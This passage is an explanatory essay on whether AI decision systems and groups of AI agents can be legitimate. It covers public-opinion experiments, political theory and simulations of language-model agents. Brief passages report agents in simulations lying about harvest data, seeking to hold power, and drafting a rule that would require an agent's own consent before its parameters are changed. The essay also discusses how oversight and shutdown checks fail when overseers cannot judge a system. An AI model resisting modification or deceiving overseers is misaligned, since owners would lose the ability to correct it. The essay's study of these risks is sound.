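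Two of the researchers had earlier run a similar experiment on the EU budget, with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. It compared decisions made by politicians alone, by politicians based on an AI system's proposals, and by the AI system alone. The table shows how far average ratings for the two arrangements with AI differed from those for politicians alone, on the five-point scale.

| Rating | EU budget: AI proposes, politicians decide | EU budget: AI decides alone | Wind turbines: AI proposes, authority decides |
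|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.26 | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| Throughput | No clear difference | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Output: goals | No clear difference | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Output: favourability | No clear difference | −0.35 | No clear difference |

When people kept the final decision, involving AI made the process seem slightly less participatory but had little other effect. The wind study was large enough to provide evidence that any other effects were small. For throughput, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.1, so a difference as large as a fifth of a point is unlikely.

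The wind study doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a citizens' council gives people more say than ordinary planning does. Lünich and colleagues note that the gap in input might be smaller if the AI system replaced a normal planning office. The budget experiment had no citizens' council and found a similar gap, but there the software took over some of elected politicians' work. In both cases, people may have objected more to losing a form of representation than to the software.

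The budget experiment also shows that low regard for the existing arrangement doesn't make people welcome AI. Participants rated that arrangement only 1.9 out of 5 on average for input, and still rated the versions with AI lower.

General opinions can be harsher than reactions to a particular case. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. They also tested whether a crisis makes people more accepting, by having some participants read a quotation from the economics minister, who called the dispute over energy a weapon. The quotation had no detectable effect on legitimacy, perhaps because the study ran in summer 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made energy a security issue for most Germans.

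Waldman and Martin tested public decisions with different stakes. Each respondent rated thirty short scenarios about repairing potholes, funding schools, assigning police patrols, providing health services or granting parole. In some surveys a group of people made the decisions, and in others a computer program did. The scenarios also varied the source of the data, the error rate and the form of oversight.

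Having a person oversee the program raised its perceived legitimacy, most of all for high-stakes decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare. Mistakes lowered perceived legitimacy more when people made them than when a program did. This seems to conflict with research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But a manager might stop using a program after it makes a mistake and still think it was a proper way to decide.

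However, human oversight had no detectable effect in Yurrita and colleagues' loan study, which asked about fairness instead of legitimacy. The clearest pattern is that people prefer some human involvement to none. Lünich and colleagues report the same preference from several other studies. Some studies find that human decision-makers seem fairer than algorithms, and others find the opposite.

The effect of country is harder to judge. The turbine and budget experiments had German participants, while Waldman and Martin's scenarios came from American public policy. None of these researchers tested the same scenario in several countries, so any difference in results could be due to either the scenarios or the participants' nationality.

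### A good result or a fair process

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys on companies' decisions and found that good outcomes made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. Several common safeguards, such as notices and impact statements, generally did not. An opportunity to appeal helped when the outcome was bad.

Suppose a bank uses software to refuse a loan. A notice saying "we use automated tools" would probably add little to the bank's legitimacy, while a route to appeal might make the refusal more acceptable. But neither an appeal nor a good outcome would make up for the software considering the applicant's race or the day of the week. Martin and Waldman found that using arbitrary or morally dubious factors cancelled most of the other gains in legitimacy.

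Whether outcomes matter more than procedure therefore depends on what counts as procedure. A good outcome increases acceptance more than a notice does, but it can't make up for a decision made on unacceptable grounds. If those grounds count as part of the procedure, then procedure sometimes matters more than the outcome.

Other evidence suggests that outcomes matter a great deal. Waldman and Martin cite research on American courts in which people who disagreed with a ruling tended to think the judge or court less legitimate, which challenges Tyler's emphasis on process. In an online experiment, participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than being told it was very biased against some groups.

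The wind study contains a similar hint. Participants who liked wind power were much more likely to accept the decision and to call the process fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Their attitude to turbines predicted these ratings far better than AI involvement did. The researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else might explain the connection, but wanting more turbines probably had some influence.

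Explanations may help people who get bad news. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people thought decisions were fairer when they received clear reasons specific to their case. These reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. This fits Tyler's theory and may also explain why notices did so little for companies, since a general notice discloses that software is used but doesn't explain why an applicant was rejected.

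The evidence on appeals is less consistent. Appeals helped after bad outcomes in Martin and Waldman's surveys, but Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios found no benefit from any of their designs for appealing Facebook's moderation decisions. People may view appeals more favorably when they read about one in a short scenario than when they have to write one.

### Hearing from the winning side

Researchers can test whether a process helps people accept defeat by running an experiment in which every participant loses. Political scientists call this acceptance *losers' consent*, though it is an attitude toward a decision rather than permission for it.

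In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half of the 181 used an interactive chart that placed the other participants by their predicted support for the proposal and let users listen to clips from their interviews. Users had to look at three people with different views before continuing. The final result always went against the participant.

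Among people who hadn't had an interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.71 would move an average person above about 76% of the comparison group. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. The chart didn't measurably change which policies people supported, so they seem to have trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it.

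The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't significantly increase their trust. The chart raised trust by an estimated 0.71 standard deviations without the interview, but by only 0.18 with it. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested in the process and minded more when they lost.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that giving people a voice will reconcile them to the result. An organisation that asks someone to spend 45 minutes telling their life story raises their expectations, and they may feel worse when it then decides against them. One participant who had the interview but not the chart said that winning the vote would mean "they must have listened" and that losing it would mean the opposite.

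Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the estimates are rough. No real policy depended on the votes. Since nobody won, the experiment also can't show whether the chart would matter more or less than winning.

### Abiri's case for recognition

If people can reject a system that works well, technical improvements alone won't make it acceptable. Abiri therefore wants legitimacy to be a separate aim of law, alongside safety and accuracy. He means legitimacy in the sociological sense, which he calls *recognition*, meaning that the people subject to a system's power see that power as rightful. His example is social media, which made it far easier to speak and organise but left many people asking why a few companies should set the rules.

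He proposes three principles:

- *Integration.* Institutions that people already regard as entitled to make rules should make the rules for AI. For a government system, this could be a legislature or an agency that consults the public. For a company, it could be a code under a regulator's supervision. People should be able to petition for changes and get a reply.
- *Familiarity.* People should be able to find the rules, understand them and predict roughly how they will apply. Operators should publish them in plain language, keep the categories stable and announce important changes in advance. Explanations should also take a form that people in that country already trust, such as a reasoned court decision or an expert hearing.
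- *Contestation.* Anyone facing a serious decision should be able to get an impartial second look within a published deadline. The reviewer needs access to the full record, and appeals should lead to changes in the rules as well as in single cases.

For the benefits office, integration would mean that the council sets the limits on suspensions, and familiarity would mean that claimants can read which factors count against them. At the loading bay, residents are unlikely to recognise a timetable set by the management company's software as legitimate. They might recognise a city by-law on night deliveries, even if it allowed some early lorries.

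Abiri would go further for powerful AI models by having the public write the principles that steer them, through procedures such as citizens' assemblies. He also wants local additions, because people in different countries won't all accept the same group's authority to write those principles. The companies would have to follow the result, so outsiders would have more power than in the consultations that Anthropic and OpenAI have run.

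The principles draw on a lot of earlier research, but Abiri doesn't test them together. The experiments support parts of them. Specific reasons and appeals can help, but Martin and Waldman's results on notices suggest that publishing documents will achieve little by itself. Abiri partly anticipates this by warning that disclosure without a way to act on it can reduce trust.

Abiri's distinction between thin and thick legality raises a more serious problem. *Thin* legality means the outward forms of law, such as published rules and consistent procedures. *Thick* legality also requires the public to write the rules, hear the reasons for them and be able to challenge them. He cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that thin legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate, even online censorship, although signs of fair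 treatment had a larger effect.

That finding helps explain why people accept rules, but it also shows that a government can increase acceptance without giving anyone more control. Abiri calls the corporate version "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes policies and appoints review boards that change very little. He expects acceptance built on form alone to be fragile in democracies, where people want to help write the rules and have a chance to object. That seems plausible, but such acceptance may last long enough to do a lot of harm.

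### Mistaken and manufactured belief

Stone and Mittelstadt object to treating public belief as the test of legitimacy. Someone who says that police use of facial recognition is illegitimate isn't predicting the result of an opinion poll. If people always judged correctly, a poll would still be a convenient shortcut. But the public regarded Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as respectable companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt give three reasons why such errors are especially likely with automated systems:

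- *Habituation.* The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less people reconsider whether it should have its power. A system that runs on a platform they already depend on may benefit twice.
- *An air of objectivity.* Calculations and large datasets look impartial, although people chose the data and the goals.
- *Secrecy.* Governments must disclose at least some of what they do, while companies often own the software and keep its workings to themselves.

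The experiments reveal little about habituation, because they record reactions to an unfamiliar scenario over an hour or less. Someone who dislikes a fraud score today may stop thinking about it after five years, even if nothing about the score improves. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly to learn whether this happens.

There is better evidence that reassuring features can mislead people. In Waldman and Martin's surveys, human oversight made a program seem more legitimate even when its decisions were likely to contain significant errors. Ben Green's review of oversight policies suggests that overseers often can't catch such errors. If so, an office could make a program more acceptable to the public by adding a caseworker who approves every decision it makes.

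Fulay and colleagues' experiment unintentionally shows how easily an organiser can produce trust. The researchers made every participant lose by selecting which people appeared on the chart. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. The life stories and voices were real, but the selection created the majority. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, then heard his or her own recording and concluded that the profiles were genuine. The researchers had a good reason for this design, since they wanted to study losers, but a company could misuse the same method to defend a decision.

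People may still have good reasons to approve of a system, such as that it treats them well and is accountable to someone they elected. Stone and Mittelstadt accept public belief as a rough guide in such cases, but also want auditors to check the system against independent standards.

### Why acceptance still matters

A system that people reject may fail even if its operator has the right to use it. People who distrust a benefits office may hide changes in their income or avoid applying for money they are entitled to. If they think its checks are proper, the office can rely more on honest answers and less on investigation.

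Compliance is a poor measure of whether people believe an authority is legitimate. Someone who paid a Robodebt demand because she couldn't disprove it hadn't necessarily accepted the government's right to make it.

The need for public acceptance can also put pressure on those in power. Stone and Mittelstadt note that organisations need public support to operate, so they may change their practices to keep it. Activists can use this pressure, as they did in campaigns against Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour. Residents above a bakery's loading bay have no vote on the delivery timetable, but if their complaints reach the bakery's customers, the owner may ask for a later lorry.

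Abiri likewise argues that resistance to an AI system can be a sign of missing authorization, unclear reasons or the lack of a way to object, and that officials shouldn't dismiss it as ignorance. This is a useful first assumption, but resistance can also come from people who would lose an unfair advantage. Landlords who profit from false claims, for example, would object to any effective check. Officials have to examine the complaint to tell the difference.

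### What a survey can support

Suppose the benefits office surveys a random sample of 1,000 claimants, and 70% say that it has the right to use the fraud score. Allowing for sampling error, the office can conclude that roughly 67% to 73% of all claimants would say so now. It can't conclude that they consented to the score, because it asked for their opinion, not their permission. And the approval of the 70% doesn't show what entitles the office to bind the other 30%.

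The average may also hide low approval among the people with the most to lose. If a tenth of claimants have several jobs and only 25% of them approve, while 75% of the others do, the overall figure is still 70%. The office should report the two groups separately, because the model suspends honest claimants with several jobs far more often than other honest claimants.

An experiment can support a claim about causes. If the office randomly sends half of the suspended claimants a specific reason and the other half a standard letter, and the first half express more trust, the reasons probably caused the difference. The office could then justify the longer letters as a way to build trust, but it would need separate evidence that the reasons were accurate.

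The office could also test how far approval depends on what people know. Before asking for opinions, it could tell a random half of respondents how often the score leads to honest claimants being suspended, both overall and among those with several jobs and a recent move. If 70% of the uninformed half approved but only 40% of the informed half did, much of the support would depend on not knowing the error rates. If 70% of both halves approved, the office would have better evidence of informed support, but it would still need the council's authority to set the threshold.

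## Whether theories of legitimacy carry over to groups of AI agents

Theories of legitimacy written for states and offices may not help us judge a group of AI agents that answers to no elected body. The benefits office can ask the council to authorize its threshold because people know who sits on the council and how to vote them out. The agents at the loading bay have no such body above them, yet they decide when lorries arrive under people's bedroom windows.

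### What the theories take for granted

*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares five philosophers who based political authority on some form of agreement. Thomas Hobbes required a sovereign strong enough to enforce the law. Locke wanted government by published, lasting laws, and thought that rulers who violate people's rights lose their claim to rule. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted people to make the laws they obey. Rawls required fair background conditions, and Robert Nozick wanted little more than the enforcement of voluntary agreements.

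Chung and Schiff treat AI as a means by which others exercise power, so they don't ask whether agents could form a political group themselves. Theories like theirs, and the usual accounts of elections and appeals, rely on six conditions that a group of agents may not meet.

The table shows whether they hold for the loading bay and for an invented open market in which 4,000 firms across a city use agents to trade delivery slots with each other. Any firm can add, copy or withdraw an agent at any moment, and nobody draws up an overall timetable.

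| Assumption | Loading bay | Open market |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable ruler | The management company, which runs the scheduling agent | Perhaps nobody, though someone maintains the trading software |
| A fairly stable membership | Three shops and ten flats | Agents come and go by the minute |
| Officials who can be called to account | The company's manager | Each owner for its own agent, but nobody for the overall pattern |
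| Rules people can follow | Yes, if the company publishes them | Published rules, plus habits among the agents that no person may have noticed |
| Time to object | Seconds, unless the company adds a delay | Seconds, and an owner who waits loses the slot |
| Power to leave or resist | Shops can go back to booking by telephone, but residents would have to move house | Owners can leave at a cost, but residents can't |

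At the loading bay, most of the assumptions hold if the company, rather than the agents, counts as the ruler. The company could also fix the lack of time by adding a delay. The residents cannot leave, which is a problem, but people who live under a city council have much the same one. Existing theories therefore apply fairly well to the loading bay.

Theories of legitimacy are harder to apply to the open market. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems are now actors in society, because people and institutions have to treat their outputs as decisions. A market is not an actor, it says, because it emerges from what many participants do and can't be responsible for a particular decision. Farzulla would instead look for whoever adopted and maintains the market's rules. That would identify someone responsible for the trading software, but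 not for a habit that develops among the agents, such as leaving the noisiest slots to the street whose shops bid least.

Voting is unreliable when the membership is unstable. Suppose 4,000 firms have one agent each, and the agents change the rules by majority vote. A firm that starts 4,000 extra copies of its agent controls 4,001 votes against 3,999. Giving each firm one vote would prevent this if someone could verify who owns each agent. A compulsory pause for objections would also require someone to impose it on every firm at once. In both cases, whoever did this would be something like a ruler of the market and would also need legitimacy.

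### Ostrom's commons

People have long governed some resources without putting one ruler in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom identified eight principles behind arrangements that lasted.

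| Principle | What agents could do at the loading bay | What only people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Check that a request comes from a listed shop | Decide who belongs on the list |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Move slots when traffic changes | Mention what no sensor records, such as a baby asleep upstairs |
| A say in changing the rules for those they affect | Draft and compare proposals | Accept a rule that costs them something |
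| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Log every arrival | Dismiss a monitor who hides breaches |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Move a late shop down the queue | Bear the loss |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Resolve two claims to one slot | Judge whether an alarm at five is too loud |
| Outside authorities that let users organise | Nothing | Leave the building to run its own bay |
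| Layers of organisation in larger systems | Pass bookings between buildings | Divide powers between building, street and city |

Agents can do much of the daily work, but they have nothing of their own to lose, so penalties have to fall on their owners. In the open market, a barred firm could return under another name. Without an outside body to check identities, neither the agents nor the honest owners could then enforce the boundaries or make penalties effective.

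Ostrom explained why some arrangements last, but that doesn't show they have a right to bind people. The three shops could follow most of her principles among themselves for decades while the residents kept losing sleep. Her principle that "those they affect" should have a say in changing the rules would protect the residents only if that phrase included people who don't use the bay.

### Fisheries run by language models

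Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can manage shared resources. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery. Candidates proposed policies, the other agents elected one of them, and everyone then chose privately how much to take. Elected leadership raised the researchers' measure of social welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. Only the leader saw the true harvest figures, and in some runs the instructions allowed agents to lie about them. Because the winning policy didn't bind anyone, the leader's role was closer to that of an adviser than a government.

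*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the votes binding. Five agents fished a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round. They could write laws as short computer programs that set catch limits, moved savings or expelled members. Software tested each proposed law on a copy of the lake and showed voters the predicted effects. A law that won a majority stayed in force in later rounds.

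When the lake could support everyone, groups finished without starvation in 30 of 40 runs with lawmaking and 21 of 40 without it. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's six main comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake's sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four agents. Only one of 40 groups with lawmaking avoided starvation, and none did without it.

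Of the laws the agents proposed, 17% would have expelled a named member, and fewer than 2% of those passed. Adding a shared reserve of 100 units raised the number of groups that avoided starvation from one to eleven, and ten of the eleven kept all five members. When the agents were allowed to reason for longer, eleven groups also avoided starvation, but all eleven had removed members. The two results are equal under Rehm's main measure because it counts only starvation as failure.

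The votes also depended heavily on presentation. Rehm took one expulsion law and varied what voters saw. When the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, 8% of ballots were in favor. When the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effect, 55% were in favor, although most of the voters mentioned the expulsion in their explanations.

In another test, adding one sentence to the prompt changed how willing agents were to vote for their own removal when fish were scarce. Approval was 91% with a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% with one about self-interest. Wording can sway human voters too, but when the effect is this large, whoever writes the prompt largely decides the vote. If the management company wrote the prompts for the shops' agents, a unanimous vote among them would be weak evidence of what the shop owners wanted.

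Reminding agents of fair procedure (that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning) lowered approval for expelling another member by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 points when agents were told that the expelled member would not survive.

### Voted rules and imposed ones

If agents' votes are this easy to steer, it might be better for outsiders to write the agents' rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared the two approaches. In one of its three games, six agents each received 10 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally. If everyone contributed everything, 60 tokens became 90, but each token returned only a quarter of a token to the agent who gave it, so each agent had an incentive to keep its tokens.

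Some groups of agents had no constitution, others could vote on amendments every ten turns, and a third set had to follow a constitution that an automated search had found by trying many versions. The imposed constitution scored 0.47 on a scale that combined productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for voted rules and 0.33 for no rules. The imposed rules required agents to contribute all their tokens and to spend one token punishing anyone who didn't.

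The researchers then changed the multiplier to 0.75, so that a full pool shrank from 60 tokens to 45. The imposed constitution, which still required everyone to contribute, now came last with 0.48, behind no rules (0.51) and voted rules (0.54). Agents that could see the new conditions had adapted their rules to them, as one would expect from Ostrom's second principle.

According to Niranjani and colleagues, none of the 30 voting groups they examined proposed punishment. But they quote a voted rule with a 5% penalty for contributing too little. So the agents seem never to have voted to pay to punish each other, though they may still accept other kinds of penalties. All the agents ran on one model, and a different model might behave differently.

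Good imposed rules are also hard to write. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which introduced the search method, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a constitution for a similar game. The model had information about how the game worked and what the researchers wanted to maximise, but its constitution did 67% worse than the one the search found.

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) tested a charter in a simulated state with 17 agents, including citizens, legislators and a prime minister. Its index counted language that suggested clinging to power, such as a call to ban the opposition from a debate. The index fell from 1.85 under minimal rules to 0.92 with a charter that protected minorities and public welfare, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also ran the debates. But the researchers put the charter in the agents' prompts without a vote,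 and the agents may only have learned to avoid the phrases that the index counted. Each version was also run only a few times.

A longer simulation shows that a peaceful record can mean little. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for about two weeks and required 70% approval for proposals. The town whose agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no crimes or deaths, but 98% of its votes were in favour, and the company suspected rubber-stamping. The town that used GPT-5-mini had only two crimes, but all its agents died within a week because none did enough to survive. Claude agents in a mixed town did commit crimes. Emergence AI ran each town only once and doesn't claim that the models caused the differences.

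### A standard for institutions without a common electorate

None of these simulations measured the interests of outsiders like the residents. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposed a standard that gives outsiders a larger role. The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for countries that share no electorate. All of these bodies would fail a strict democratic test.

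Buchanan and Keohane argue that a global governance institution can be legitimate without being fully democratic. Democratic states must continue to consent to it. It must respect basic human rights, do better than feasible alternatives and largely keep to its own aims and procedures. It must also release enough information for outsiders, such as campaign groups, to challenge both what it does and how it is held accountable.

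Agents could supply much of the evidence. The scheduling agent could compare its timetable with a simple first-come rule, reject any slot that blocks the fire exit, and publish a log of which rules it applied. People would have to give consent and decide which rights no timetable may violate. The three shop owners represent only their shops, so they are a poor substitute for democratic states, which are supposed to represent all their citizens. A city council would be a better substitute.

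The open market has no common aims, so neither the agents nor their owners can show that it keeps to its aims. Some people may also be worse off even when the average effect is good. Suppose the market cuts lorry traffic by a tenth but moves most night deliveries to two streets. The city as a whole is better off than under the alternative, but people on those streets have nobody to complain to. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the city would first need to make some body responsible for the market.

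### Power that nobody can check

Pettit's account of freedom depends on what the powerful *could* do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel and the slave couldn't stop him. Pettit calls this *domination*. The management company dominates the residents in this sense even in a month when no lorry comes before nine, since it could bring back the five o'clock slot whenever it liked.

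Agents can help enforce a limit on this power. A program that rejects every booking before seven will reject the bakery's, no matter how good its offer is. But if the company can switch the program off, the residents still depend on the company's goodwill. Only people can change that, by giving the residents a share of control over the limit, for example through a lease that the company can't change alone.

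In the open market, perhaps neither agents nor owners can meet the condition. Pettit generally uses "domination" only for power that a person or an organised group holds. If the lorries gather on two streets because of a habit that nobody controls, the residents there may have no dominator to restrain, even though they lose just as much sleep. This is a limit of the theory, and Jørgensen's advice to start from the people affected is more useful here than looking for a dominator.

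People can't control a decider unless they can judge its work, even when they know who or what it is. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that theories of government assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. It considers a hypothetical system far more capable than any human institution, with a limited task, a mandate that must be renewed regularly, and humans who can shut it down. It then applies six tests: legitimacy, accountability, correctability, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience when something fails.

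The best case for this position comes from how accountability works now. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but parliament can still question its governor and replace her, so one check makes up for the weakness of another. If the overseers can no longer tell good work from bad, they can't use the explanations, assess the answers or know when a penalty is due, so the checks fail together. A shutdown switch has the same weakness, because someone has to recognise when to use it.

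The paper distinguishes *opacity*, which better tools might fix, from *incomprehensibility*, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. According to the paper, institutional design might handle the limits on scope and the danger of relying on one system, but incomprehensible reasoning and permanent domination would need new theory.

Critics can object that the choice of tests guarantees this result. The tests come from democratic theories that require rulers to be understandable, so a ruler no one can understand is bound to fail. The paper replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and sentencing software. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it doesn't prove that comprehension is necessary. Someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject the comprehension requirement,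 although she would need a way to check those outcomes.

The argument also concerns a single system. Its author acknowledges that several systems with different objectives might check each other and change some of the conclusions. At the loading bay, the residents understand a lorry at five in the morning, but the number and speed of the deals make oversight difficult. The checks can still fail together. If the agents' log leaves out the flats, an auditor who relies on it will get a misleading account, ask the wrong questions and penalise nobody.

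### Borrowed legitimacy

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. A state can renew its legitimacy through elections and public hearings, but an AI system can't apologise or promise reform, so people outside the system have to repair the damage when its decisions go wrong. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues therefore want audits, oversight bodies and ways to contest decisions that connect a system's outputs to human justifications.

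Their example of British school grades in 2020 supports this view. The government cancelled exams because of the pandemic and assigned grades with an algorithm that marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government returned to teachers' assessments. Pupils needed ministers who feared the voters and had the power to withdraw the algorithm, rather than reasons or regret from the algorithm itself. Tracing authority this way also prevents a company from treating its software as a separate decision-maker when something goes wrong, as Air Canada tried to do.

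The position works less well when many parties lend authority. Each shop can lend its agent authority over its own deliveries, but no shop has authority over the residents' sleep, so the three shops can't lend it together either. The management company might have a little more authority to lend, depending on its leases. In the open market, even 4,000 valid grants of authority may leave the overall pattern unauthorized.

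Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' account of borrowed legitimacy has another weakness. They say people transfer legitimacy to a system when they rely on it and accept its outputs as objective. That may explain descriptive legitimacy but not normative legitimacy, since a caseworker who follows a score out of habit isn't entitled to hand over her office's powers. Their account is stronger if borrowing requires a valid grant from someone who had the power to make it.

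### Giving agents institutions of their own

A more ambitious approach would let agents make some of their own rules inside institutions that people design. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes an economy of agents with separate branches of government, in which agents deliberate and vote on rules and a blockchain enforces them. Rehm notes that the paper reports no completed evaluation.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, is closer to the loading bay example. It proposes a constitution that would bind every agent admitted to a building, no matter who made the agent, and would govern how lesser rules change. The constitution would be harder to amend than an ordinary rule, and a mechanism separate from the agents would enforce it. For the loading bay, the constitution could include the rule "no lorry before seven unless the flats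 agree" and let the agents trade all later slots. A separate checker would then reject the five o'clock booking before anyone ordered the lorry.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) support the human side of this position in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*. They want people to define and record every agent's objectives, so that responsibility can be traced to a person, and to lead the audits. They don't propose self-government by agents. They warn that adding more software to control software could leave people less and less room to decide anything, and they prefer many centres of human oversight with local trials.

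The best argument for combining the two is speed. Agents can make deals in a few seconds, too quickly for a manager to read every one, but a constitutional rule can stop a bad deal in time. Agents could also adjust the lesser rules faster than a committee could, as the voting groups did when the value of the shared pool fell.

Recorded goals, however, don't authorize what the agents do together. An auditor could read all three shop owners' instructions and see nothing wrong, because none mentions the residents. The record would have to include limits that protect outsiders, written with the help of the residents or someone entitled to act for them.

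Agents might also claim a say over themselves. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents that drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents raised rules on copying and on a machine version of "consent" to changes in an agent's own parameters. The draft is weak evidence that the agents have interests, since models learn from human writing, which is full of constitutions and rights. A binding consent rule could also do harm. If the bakery's agent had to agree before anyone could modify it, its owner might be unable to stop it from booking the five o'clock lorry.
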